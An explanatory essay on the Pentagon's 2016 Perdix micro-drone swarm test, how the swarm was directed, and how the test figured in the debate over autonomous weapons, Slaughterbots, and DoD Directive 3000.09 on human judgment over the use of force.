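# The Perdix drone swarm in the debate over autonomous weapons

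## What Perdix was and what the 2016 test showed

Perdix is a small, unarmed, battery-powered drone. The US Department of Defense's Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) flew it in swarms in 2015 and 2016. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so an operator directs the group rather than each drone. In October 2016, three Navy fighter jets released 103 Perdix over China Lake, a weapons range in California. The Department of Defense announced the flight in January 2017 as a demonstration of "one of the world's largest micro-drone swarms".

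The flight soon became a stock example in the argument over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Perdix carried no weapon, but it entered the argument because it showed that a large number of cheap aircraft could coordinate in the air without a pilot for each one. Kelsey Atherton drew the connection in Popular Science's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines*, writing that "developing autonomy is the hard part; turning it into a weapon isn't." If Atherton was right, the SCO had already done the hard part of building a swarming weapon. Judging that claim requires knowing which decisions the drones' software made and which ones people made.

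### From a student project to China Lake

The design began as a university project with a civilian-sounding purpose. Tao writes in *The 550 mph Firefly* that between 2010 and 2012, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on a commission for a small expendable drone that would drop from a full-sized aircraft at 30,000 feet and fly a one-hour environmental monitoring mission by itself. It had to fit a cartridge of about 2 by 2.5 by 7 inches because the preferred launcher was a flare dispenser, which military jets use to eject flares that mislead heat-seeking missiles. The students called their folding aircraft "Locust". Tao and Hansman (2016), in *Development of an In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV*, describe a 220-gram version with a 10-gram payload. A streamer slowed its fall to about 40 metres per second, the protective case opened, and the wings unfolded.

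Locust was very probably the ancestor of Perdix, although neither of these accounts uses the name Perdix. The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* traces the drone to a design from MIT's aeronautics department that MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the university's defence research centre, developed into Perdix in 2013. Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video* dates the student design to 2010 and adds that the folding-wing aircraft had to survive a launch load of 300 times the force of gravity before the laboratory took it over.

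The SCO was a natural home for such a thing. Ash Carter, later Secretary of Defense, created the office in 2012 to find new uses for existing systems and commercial technology, on a shorter timescale than DARPA, the Pentagon's better-known research agency. Its first director, the physicist Will Roper, recalled the reasoning in CSIS's *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024): rivals were catching up with expensive American equipment, so the military needed "things we could lose", networked with the aircraft and ships it could not afford to lose. Roper did not mention Perdix on that occasion, but the drone fits the description closely. As Roper told reporters in Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet’s Flare Dispensers* (2016), every component had a commercial part number, and anyone could order the parts and build one. The engineers revised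 the design after each round of tests, much as phone makers do, and by the end of 2016 they had reached the sixth generation. (Roper had spoken of a seventh that September; the SCO's own fact sheet describes "Gen 7" as still in the works.)

The Air Force Test Pilot School first dropped Perdix drones from the air in September 2014, using the flare canisters of F-16 fighters at Edwards Air Force Base. The SCO says Perdix flew 90 missions in Alaska in September 2015 during Northern Edge, a US Pacific Command exercise. The missions included surveillance over land and sea, and one used a swarm of 20 drones. Vice dates the exercise to June 2015 and counts 72 launches, and neither source explains the difference. By September 2016, Roper put the total at more than 500 flights, about 300 of them from aircraft.

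The next test took place at China Lake on October 25, 2016, according to NAVAIR, the Navy's air systems command, which called it a "graduation exercise". The CBS programme *60 Minutes* filmed it. Roper admitted on camera that he had at first thought the invitation was a horrible idea because he feared failing in public. The swarm was more than three times the size of anything the team had tried before, according to the segment, which CBS has since reissued in 60 Minutes' *Military Drones*. Much of the test was mechanical, as the drones had to survive the heavy shock of ejection at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius, then unfold and fly. The Department of Defense reported that the all-commercial design had proved reliable under those conditions.

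### Size, speed and reach

A Perdix weighs 290 grams and has a wingspan of 11.8 inches, a body of 6.5 inches and propellers of 2.6 inches. The SCO lists its airspeed as more than 40 to 60 knots and its endurance as more than 20 minutes. The SCO publishes no range, but in 20 minutes the drone would cover about 13 nautical miles (25 kilometres) at 40 knots, or 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) at 60 knots.

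These are minimum figures for still air, since the SCO gives both speed and endurance as "more than". Wind greatly affects such a light aircraft, and a 20-knot headwind halves the ground speed of a drone flying at 40 knots. The distances are one-way, and any time spent circling over a field comes out of the same 20 minutes. A piloted jet would therefore have to carry the swarm most of the way, and the drones could then search a particular place for a short while. At China Lake, the CBS crew filmed them coming down as their batteries ran out.

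### How an operator directed the swarm

One person cannot steer a hundred drones individually, so the SCO created a set of "plays", a term borrowed from sport. An operator calls a play, such as surveilling a field, and the drones' software works out how to run it. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who then directed Duke University's robotics programme, told Smithsonian magazine that a playbook lets people tell a robot team what they want without typing code.

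The sequence, as Roper described it to Defense One and *60 Minutes*, runs roughly as follows.

1. Each drone leaves the jet inside its canister, sheds the canister, unfolds and steadies itself in flight.
2. It opens radio links to the other drones.
3. The group receives its mission. The operator addresses the swarm as a whole and gives no orders to single drones.
4. The drones exchange messages about where they are and what they are doing, many times a second at first, and the software divides the mission among them.
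5. They fly their shares of it, and the division changes if drones join or drop out.

Roper said step four aims for a "good enough" solution, not a perfect plan. The early moments look "helter-skelter", Roper said, but the group converges on a solution and acts on it faster than a person could. In an example from CBS News' *Preview* of the programme, the team told a group of drones to "go fly down the road", and the drones allocated the task among themselves. The larger swarm of 103 drones had to patrol three square miles. An even split would give each drone about 19 acres, but the SCO has not said how the software divided the area.

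Perdix has no lead drone. In a conventional formation, an enemy who shoots down the lead aircraft may disrupt the rest, but every Perdix drone communicates with every other, so the others can continue if any one is lost. Roper said the drones "are a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain for decision-making", a description later writers often repeated. It is a little misleading, because the "brain" is software on each drone plus the radio traffic between them, and it decides where each drone goes.

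The drones had real freedom in how they carried out a task, but they could not change the task itself. An operator who told them to watch a field could count on them to keep watching it. The Strategic Capabilities Office says this limit is why operators can predict the swarm's behaviour without managing every detail.

### What the demonstration showed

The Department of Defense credited the swarm with three "advanced swarm behaviors": collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and self-healing. Neither its release nor the SCO's fact sheet defines these terms, but the footage and the descriptions of the control method make their practical meaning fairly clear.

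Collective decision-making means that the drones divide the work in step four by exchanging messages, with no central controller. Adaptive formation flying means that they adjust their positions relative to one another as the task changes. Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs* says the official video shows them flying in a straight line, a horseshoe and a circle, and CBS footage shows them drawing into a tighter group as they descended. Self-healing means that the swarm, rather than the individual drone, recovers from a failure. When one drone fails, the rest close the gap and take over its share of the work without waiting for a human instruction.

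These are considerable achievements for such light aircraft, but the published material is too thin to judge how considerable. The release and the fact sheet do not report how many drones failed during the flight, whether the team removed some on purpose to test the self-healing, how well the swarm covered its patrol area, or what happened when radio links broke. They give no payload for the finished drone and do not specify what sensors the 103 carried. *60 Minutes* noted at the time that "reams of data" still awaited analysis. Some of the omissions were deliberate. UAS Vision's *Pentagon Office Plans Drone Swarms*, a repost of a *Washington Post* report from March 2016, described the specifics of what the drones could do as classified. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the swarm flew, formed up and followed orders, but gives very little indication of how well it would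 have done so against an enemy trying to jam it.

### The official purpose

The SCO describes Perdix as "capable of low-altitude Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (ISR) and other missions". Defense One, reporting from Roper's briefing a few weeks before the China Lake flight, described the drone's focus as "surveillance, not attack". Neither official document mentions a weapon, fitted or planned.

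The Pentagon did not specify what it meant by "other missions". *60 Minutes* suggested that Perdix could act as decoys to confuse air defences, carry transmitters to jam enemy radar, or use phone cameras to hunt for fleeing terrorists along several roads at once. All of these would help someone fight, and surveillance has never been purely peaceful. Roper, explaining why the Air Force would want a reliability rating before adopting the drone, gave the example of a critical mission in which "they have to go find a target quickly". In that example, the drone finds the target and someone else decides what happens to it.

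The idea of arming Perdix came from journalists. Smithsonian magazine imagined one flying into the air intake of an enemy aircraft, or carrying explosives into a hangar. Vice pictured a swarm with tiny warheads striking hundreds of targets in a small area, "like a smart version of the military's controversial cluster bomb". Both were speculating, and neither cited a Pentagon plan to build such a weapon.

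### Perdix against the definitions

Most of the vocabulary of the weapons debate concerns the decision to attack. With a human *in the loop*, the machine needs a person's approval for each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the machine can attack on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, it attacks with no one in a position to intervene. Campaigners for new law use a broader standard, *meaningful human control*, which requires people to keep real control over selecting and attacking targets. The main diplomatic forum for these questions has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons under it in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

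The *60 Minutes* report that introduced Perdix to the public also showed a clear example of a human in the loop, in a separate project. At a Marine Corps base in Virginia, air and ground robots searched a mock village for the correspondent, David Martin, whose face their software had learned from about 50,000 pictures. They sent his coordinates to a missile boat on the Potomac, where a missile would have struck his position only if the supervising naval officer had given permission. Perdix did not identify people or point weapons as those robots did, but a viewer who saw both in one programme, under the title "The Coming Swarm", could easily have confused the two projects.

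By the definitions, Perdix had a good deal of autonomy in flight and coordination. No person steered the drones or approved their turns, but a person chose the task, and the swarm could not change it. The demonstration involved no target and no means of attack, so the categories of in, on and out of the loop do not apply. Roper's assurance in the January 2017 release that humans would "always be in the loop" was a promise about future battle networks. Atherton wrote at the time that the autonomous decision-making "appears limited to where it flies", and nothing in the official account contradicts this.

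Roper described searching roads as a possible use for Perdix, with an operator telling the swarm "what to search for". This was the closest Perdix came to target selection, because the drones would need to recognise what they were looking for, and recognition is a large part of what an autonomous weapon must do. The SCO did not report that the 103 drones had recognised anything.

Atherton's article called weaponising autonomy the easy part and gave the example of a small explosive drone commanded to fly to a given point and crash there. That drone would be a modest step from Perdix, but a person would have chosen the point, so it would be closer to a slow guided missile than to a weapon that selects its own targets. To build a weapon that selects its own targets, engineers would have to add the ability to tell a target from everything around it, and the China Lake flight provided no evidence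 about how hard that would be.

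## How campaigners and the film Slaughterbots used the example

The Pentagon announced the China Lake flight in January 2017, ten months before states held their first formal expert talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Groups that wanted a ban were looking for ways to make the danger concrete, and they used the idea of the swarm heavily. But the name Perdix appears mostly in the work of journalists and commentators, even though a swarm dropped from fighter jets seems like an obvious example for campaigners to use.

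The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began in April 2013, seeks a treaty against weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* describes a day-long conference of 60 people from 33 organisations in ten countries, and names Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch as the first coordinator. By 2024 the coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted more than 250 member organisations in over 70 countries.

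The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which is a separate American non-profit founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Its interest in autonomous weapons grew out of a wider concern about artificial intelligence. It paid for the film *Slaughterbots*.

### Who named Perdix

No known statement by the Campaign itself names Perdix. One may exist in more than a decade of briefings and speeches, but nothing suggests that the drone was central to the Campaign's case.

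In *Swarming the Battlefield*, published in The Cipher Brief in early 2017, the journalist Levi Maxey described Perdix as a "fire and forget" swarm that could crowd around targets chosen by a human operator, and suggested that it might hunt enemy forces with small explosive charges. After covering robot boats, a submarine-hunting ship, army vehicles and a Russian miniature tank, Maxey quoted Wareham, then the Campaign's global coordinator, saying that "retaining human control over use of force is a moral imperative". Wareham was talking about autonomous weapons in general, but readers could have taken the remark to be about Perdix. Maxey called Perdix semi-autonomous and said that the technology had not yet reached the stage of lethal autonomous weapons.

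Boing Boing (2018) discussed Perdix in the context of the debate over a ban on autonomous weapons and asserted that the drones "could easily be modded with lethal weaponry", without saying how. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* did not name Perdix, but it cited the Pentagon's "nonweaponized swarm of more than 100 micro drones" as a sign that prototypes were already in testing. The next sentence reported a warning from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that one person could use "antipersonnel micro robots" to kill many thousands. The article correctly described the swarm as unarmed, but putting the two sentences together invites readers to see the Pentagon's drones as an early version of the weapon Russell described.

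A commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists comes closest to using Perdix as a campaigner might. It names the drone while urging arms-control specialists to start thinking about limits on swarms. It misdates the flight to 2017, the year it was announced, and says that more than 100 vehicles "made decisions without human help", but doesn't mention that a person set their task. It does concede that nobody had yet built a true autonomous swarm.

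RealClearWorld's *Meet the Future WMD, the Drone Swarm* (2021) opens with Perdix and argues that swarms could become weapons of mass destruction. It highlights the drones' commercial components and credits MIT engineering students, rather than the Strategic Capabilities Office, with creating the swarm. This overstates the students' role, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory turned their design into Perdix. But the emphasis on cheap parts and student engineers makes the example a warning that others might build similar swarms.

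### The systems PAX chose to list

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the Campaign, published two reports that list real military systems by name. These reports show what campaigners regarded as evidence more reliably than an isolated quotation would.

In *Where to draw the line*, published in November 2017, Slijper set out to show a trend towards weapons that can select and attack targets with less and less human involvement. The paper has 25 entries, ranging from the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, to the armed sentry robots on South Korea's border. Perdix has no entry. Slijper was aware of swarms, since the paper opens with an American air force colonel's prediction that small drones will soon need no pilot with a stick and rudder, and one entry covers the XQ-06 Fi, a Turkish exploding drone whose makers intended it to operate in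 swarms.

Perdix's lack of a weapon does not fully explain why Slijper left it out, because the list includes Sea Hunter, an unarmed 40-metre ship that the Pentagon built to track submarines. At the ship's launch, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, raised the possibility of arming it, but said that people would make any decision to use lethal force. The official papers on Perdix do not suggest arming it. Slijper also included a Chinese machine that shoots mosquitoes with a laser and an Australian robot that injects poison into starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. Both find and kill living targets, which Perdix never did. Slijper gives no reason for leaving Perdix out and did not intend the list to be exhaustive, so the choice may mean little, though it fits the paper's focus on choosing and attacking targets.

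Two years later Slijper, Beck and Kayser (2019), in *State of AI*, surveyed military artificial intelligence in seven countries. Their chapter on the United States describes three programmes for cooperating drones, all run by DARPA:

- CODE was to supply software that would let existing drones work together, find targets and "engage them as appropriate under established rules of engagement".
- OFFSET aimed at swarms of 250 or more aircraft and ground robots for fighting in cities.
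- Gremlins would launch groups of drones from bombers or transport aircraft that stayed beyond the reach of enemy defences.

Gremlins is close to the Perdix idea of a larger aircraft releasing expendable ones, but neither the chapter nor the summary that FLI published that May mentions Perdix. Gronlund (2019), in *State of AI*, kept only OFFSET from the three American swarm programmes. A picture caption in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* also names Gremlins and Sea Hunter as possible parts of a future American arsenal. By then, anyone who wanted an American example could choose from projects with a more openly offensive purpose than Perdix, a surveillance drone that had flown in 2016.

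### Slaughterbots

The best-known warning about swarms came from the fictional film *Slaughterbots*. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the idea for the film came from repeated failures to explain the problem. A very senior Defense Department official had assured Russell "with a straight face" that, according to the department's experts, autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer of the *Terminator* films. Russell was worried instead that people would use enormous numbers of these weapons against other people.

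Russell wrote a one-page treatment and found a production company. Little of the treatment remained in the finished script, and the company came up with the opening scene, in which a chief executive presents a new product on stage. FLI then funded the film, which runs for just under eight minutes.

The executive works for a fictional company called StratoEnergetics, which sells a tiny drone that can recognize faces and dodge. It carries a small shaped charge, an explosive that directs its force one way. The drone flies at a mannequin and blows open its skull. Next, the executive shows many of the drones leaving an aircraft and boasts that a $25 million order would buy enough to kill half a city, "the bad half", and that nuclear weapons are obsolete. The film then turns to news reports and a family, as unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of Congress from one party and later politically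 active students. Russell appears as himself at the end to say that the film shows the results of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have".

FLI and Russell released *Slaughterbots* on November 12, 2017, and diplomats could attend a screening that month during the CCW meeting in Geneva. By late December the film had more than two million views.

Parts of the film resemble the China Lake test. In both, aircraft release small, cheap drones that coordinate in the air. But the film contains no footage of Perdix or any other real drone, because the production team generated all of its drones by computer, including the one that rests in the executive's hand. The fictional drone carries a warhead and can hover, enter buildings and stop in front of a chosen face, whereas Perdix is an unarmed fixed-wing aircraft that flies at 40 knots or more and cannot hover. Perdix does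 not come up in Crowder's interview, which covers the film's origins, its effects and the readiness of the technology. On this evidence, the film does not cite Perdix. Russell has written and lectured about autonomous weapons many times since, including in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), so the interview does not show whether Russell ever used the example elsewhere.

When Crowder asked which part of the technology was still missing, Russell replied that only engineering work remained. A good team could build a single quadcopter within a few months that flew into a building, recognised a particular person and handed them a rose. A miniature, armed, mass-produced version would take longer, but Russell guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce one in less than two years. Such a weapon also needn't be as reliable as a self-driving car, because an attacker with many of them could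 still use them effectively if each found its victim only half the time.

These estimates were guesses, although later evidence supports parts of the claim. In April 2018, a Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram shaped charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. Choussat (2026) writes that most of the necessary technology now exists, citing fist-sized reconnaissance drones at the front and semi-autonomous weapons that can track people, such as the Russian V2U. Choussat treats the complete slaughterbot as a weapon that does not exist yet.

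A sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, followed on November 30, 2021. It depicted more fictional attacks on civilians and called on the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons that target people, rather than all autonomous weapons. Russell had already suggested to Crowder that a treaty might ban antipersonnel weapons while allowing autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat.

### Why autonomy makes killing scalable

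The film's central argument is that autonomy removes a limit on the size of an attack. Remotely piloted drones need pilots, so an army attacking with ten thousand of them at once needs about ten thousand pilots. If software chooses the targets and carries out the attacks, the size of the attack depends only on how many drones the attacker can buy. "Once you turn over the ability to kill to the machine," Russell told Crowder, "you can have as much death as you want." He compared this to the way Google serves a billion customers without a billion employees, because its software can repeat the same operation more times as hardware is added.

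Autonomy therefore matters little in small attacks. Someone with a few dozen drones could just as easily use human pilots, who for now would do the job better. An attack with tens of thousands of drones would need autonomy, and Russell regards a weapon of that size as a weapon of mass destruction. The argument also explains why campaigners care so much about human control over each attack. If a person has to consider every target, the number of people available again limits the number of deaths.

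Russell returned to the point in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), this time applying it to products on sale, including the Harpy and the Kargu, a Turkish drone about the size of a football whose maker advertised autonomous attack and face recognition. A handful of these can do limited damage, but Russell asked listeners to imagine a couple of hundred thousand sent to destroy a city or an ethnic group. Better targeting would not make that less of a threat, because such an attacker needs software that can tell one kind of person from another.

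Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, added that the number of mistakes also grows with the number of drones. Even a 1 per cent error rate would produce 100 errors across 10,000 drones. In a true swarm the drones also share information, so one that mistakes a civilian for a soldier could pass the mistake to all the others.

Perdix is only partly relevant to this argument. At China Lake, an operator directed the swarm as a whole, so the aircraft did not need one pilot each. This removed the bottleneck Russell describes, but only for flying. His argument depends on removing it from the decision to kill, and Perdix involved no such decision.

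### The exchange with Paul Scharre

The most detailed criticism of the film came from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He had previously led the working group behind Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. His article appeared in the magazine IEEE Spectrum on December 22, 2017. In its opening, reproduced in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

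Scharre did not dispute that the components existed, but he objected that the film rests on four assumptions that range "from questionable, at best, to completely fanciful", as quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). Russell replied in January 2018 with Ariel Conn and two of FLI's founders, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark. Scharre responded again in February.

The film assumes that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, and Scharre doubted that they would. Russell and the co-authors held that it was still plausible for autonomous weapons to become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that a working prototype was already feasible and that the barrier was mass production. No spy agency could catch everyone who made a few drones, Russell argued, but a treaty with inspections could stop countries and companies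 from openly making swarms of them. Both sides therefore see mass production as the obstacle, but Scharre takes this as a reason to be calm and Russell as an opportunity for a treaty to work. A contributor to Lawfare disagreed with both, estimating that the weapons would be easy to mass-produce and fearing that they were inevitable. If so, Russell's alarm is justified, but a treaty would be a weaker remedy.

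Perdix would have been a relevant example here. The Department of Defense hoped to make the drones in batches of 1,000, which shows that a government wanted small swarming aircraft in large numbers. But it wanted them for surveillance, and 1,000 is far fewer than the tens of thousands in Russell's argument.

Scharre called the film's picture of helpless victims a "farce", arguing that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or net small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls for the smaller ones to fly through, which Scharre proposed to counter with several layers of defence. Russell had taken the opposite view when speaking to Crowder a few weeks earlier, saying that the Navy's laser could attack only one fairly large drone at a time and needed to stay on it for a while, and that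 designers could probably harden drones against electromagnetic pulses. Russell added that the Pentagon had spent more than a decade looking for an effective defence without any known success, but acknowledged having no access to classified work. Chicken wire may well protect a window or a doorway, but it is harder to see how it would protect a crowd in the street. Scharre's stronger point, repeated to Breaking Defense, is that a bigger threat gives more people a reason to invest in countermeasures.

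In the film, the drones soon escape from military hands. Scharre objected that governments can keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but nobody can keep the underlying technology from them, because hobby drones and the software to make them crudely autonomous are already everywhere. A ban would therefore leave the most likely terrorist weapon untouched. Russell responded by comparing drones to chemical weapons, whose recipes are easy to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention has still kept large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies must check who is placing big orders. Drone makers could make the same checks. Russell and his co-authors wrote in their reply that Scharre's view of a ban as ineffective or counterproductive was "inconsistent with the historical record". The comparison is persuasive for weapons in bulk, but it implies that small numbers will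 get through.

Scharre doubted that terrorists could organise attacks on the scale of the film. Within a few weeks, as Scharre (2018) noted in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, non-state groups had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker. Scharre expected more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, and eventually true swarming, but still thought it unlikely that these groups would reach a scale that deserved the term "weapons of mass destruction".

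Scharre also argued that the weapons in the film are quite discriminating, since they kill the people their users select, and that a ban might not cover them. This is a fair point against anyone who objects to autonomous weapons only because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It does not answer Russell's main argument that accurate selection makes a massacre easier to carry out.

By the end, the disagreement had narrowed. At the start of the February article, reproduced in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre observed that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen in practice, for reasons that have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. The China Lake flight was evidence about the engineering, on which Scharre and Russell largely agreed.

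## The Pentagon's answer: human control and Directive 3000.09

Scharre and Russell disagreed mostly about what governments would choose to do with swarms. The Pentagon had already said in January 2017, ten months before *Slaughterbots* came out, that people would stay in charge of killing. Its written policy, Directive 3000.09, dated from 2012 and was less strict than officials' public statements.

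### What officials said about Perdix

The January 2017 release deals with human control in two sentences. According to the Department of Defense, Roper stressed that in the future battle network "humans will always be in the loop", and systems such as the micro-drones would help people "make better decisions faster". The quoted words are the press office's paraphrase of Roper. Neither the release nor the SCO's fact sheet names Directive 3000.09.

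Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, did not mention it either. This is a little surprising, because he had issued the original Directive as deputy secretary, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In his quoted statement, Carter congratulated the SCO on innovation that would keep the country "a step ahead of our adversaries".

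The connection came from 60 Minutes on January 8, 2017, the day before the release, when David Martin told viewers that a Pentagon directive required autonomous systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Martin quoted the directive after an interview in which a Marine captain had just said that the Corps was looking into robots that could shoot back, not while he was talking about Perdix.

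Martin then said that General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, interpreted this to mean that only humans would make life-or-death decisions, even though machines could make them faster and sometimes better. When Martin asked why a better machine shouldn't decide, Selva replied that whether to let a machine take a life "without the intervention of a human" was an ethical question. Martin asked if he knew where this was headed, and Selva said he did not.

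Selva made the same point in a 2016 talk, calling the handover of the decision to inflict violence "a fairly bright line that we're not willing to cross" (quoted in Scharre, 2017, *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*). In July 2017, he told a Senate committee that it was not reasonable "to put robots in charge" of whether to take a human life. Robert Work, then deputy secretary, had given a similar assurance about the Sea Hunter ship. All of these remarks concerned other machines or autonomy in general. Of the four officials, only Roper spoke about human control in an announcement about Perdix, and he was referring to future networks.

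According to Scharre's note, more than thirty countries already had defensive weapons, such as the ship-based Aegis and the land-based Patriot, with modes that fire at incoming threats automatically while a person supervises. The "bright line" therefore could not have required a person to approve every shot, and it makes more sense as a line about killing people.

### What the Directive requires

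The Directive determines which weapons need an extra review, but it neither prohibits nor permits any particular type, according to Lawfare. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the policy recalls in War on the Rocks that many colleagues believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine a secret stockpile of them.

Much depends on three definitions in the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

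- An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator can step in and stop it.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank them and time the shot.
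- A *specific target group* is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify.

Both kinds of weapon must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the document never uses the phrase "in the loop". Reviewers have to check that people can exercise judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon, so some of that judgment can come well before an attack.

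The standard does set practical requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Engineers have to test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and lawyers must review the weapon.

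Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the post Selva held in 2017, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as missiles. Systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

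It is unclear how much effect the review has. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service reported that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the department had kept the cases secret.

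The 2023 revision made the process clearer without making it much stricter. According to Breaking Defense, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a working group to advise on reviews and paragraphs of ethical principles for AI, but no major new limits. The Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), describes the core of the directive as unchanged.

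The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version shortens this to "an operator", but a machine still cannot fill the role because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

Human Rights Watch judged the revised policy an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, warned that the policy could make these weapons easier to develop. The worry is reasonable because many officials had mistaken the directive for a prohibition, and correcting that mistake removes a reason for caution.

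### Why the Directive never covered Perdix

The Directive did not apply to the unarmed Perdix drones that the SCO flew. The 2012 version, which GlobalSpec reproduces, excludes "unarmed, unmanned platforms". The 2023 version excludes unarmed platforms "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous" and separately excludes systems that are not weapons. The SCO therefore needed no senior review under this policy at China Lake and did not have to meet its standard of human judgment.

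This is probably why the release and the fact sheet do not mention the Directive. It also means the flight is not evidence of how well the Directive works as a restraint.

A different payload could change how the Directive applies to Perdix. If the SCO had fitted the drone with transmitters to jam enemy radar, one of the uses that 60 Minutes suggested, it might have counted as a weapon, because the Directive covers non-kinetic force. Under the current text, it could still have skipped the senior review as a non-lethal system aimed at objects. An explosive charge would bring the drone fully within the policy, and whether it needed the review would then depend on who picked the targets.

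### One order under three standards

Suppose an operator controls a swarm of armed drones and wants to destroy enemy trucks. The operator might see a column of twelve trucks on a video feed and order the swarm to attack it. Or the operator might have seen no trucks and order the swarm to attack any enemy truck it finds in a certain valley during the next 20 minutes. Both orders resemble a Perdix "play".

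| Standard | "Attack that column" | "Attack any enemy truck in the valley" |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Allowed if a person approves each strike | Allowed only if each drone reports what it has found and waits for approval |
| Appropriate human judgment (Directive 3000.09) | Allowed as semi-autonomous, with no senior review | Allowed after senior review, or with a waiver |
| Meaningful human control | Probably allowed, if the operator understands the situation and can stop the attack | Probably forbidden, because software picks the trucks |

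If an operator orders the swarm to attack a particular column of trucks, the column is a specific target group. Under the Directive, a person has then selected the targets, even if software decides which drone hits which truck. An order to attack any enemy truck specifies only a class of target, which makes the same swarm an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could still approve it if the limits on time and area were good enough and the tests went well.

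Meaningful human control is harder to apply because control is a matter of degree. Its supporters could accept the attack on the column if the operator had looked at the trucks and had good reason to think they were military. In the valley, nobody would know which trucks the swarm would hit, or who was in them, until it hit them. Some campaigners might accept a narrow enough order, such as one limited to a closed military road for two minutes, but the Directive's standard allows far broader ones.

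The wording of the Directive's definition has also caused confusion. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute that nobody really knew what "select" meant: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The current glossary defines target selection as identifying a target or group "for engagement". In the valley, the operator describes the target and the drone finds something that fits the description. Under the rule that a class of targets is not a specific group, the drone has made the selection.

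Roper's assurance is stricter than the Directive if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, that a person must approve every attack. The Directive has a procedure for authorizing weapons that attack without such approval. Selva's explanation on 60 Minutes went further than the Directive in the same way.

But Roper did not define the term. If giving the swarm its mission is enough to put a person in the loop, both orders satisfy his promise, and it rules out very little. The promise was also only a statement of intent by the head of one office, while the Directive binds the whole department until someone rewrites it.

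### One operator and a hundred drones

The campaigners object to this kind of control on the grounds that one person cannot judge each attack by a hundred drones. If 103 Perdix drones were armed and each found one vehicle during a 20-minute flight, an operator who had to approve every strike would have less than 12 seconds for each, even working without a pause. In practice the requests would arrive in bunches. An operator who spent a minute on each could approve only 20, and most of the swarm would run out of battery while waiting.

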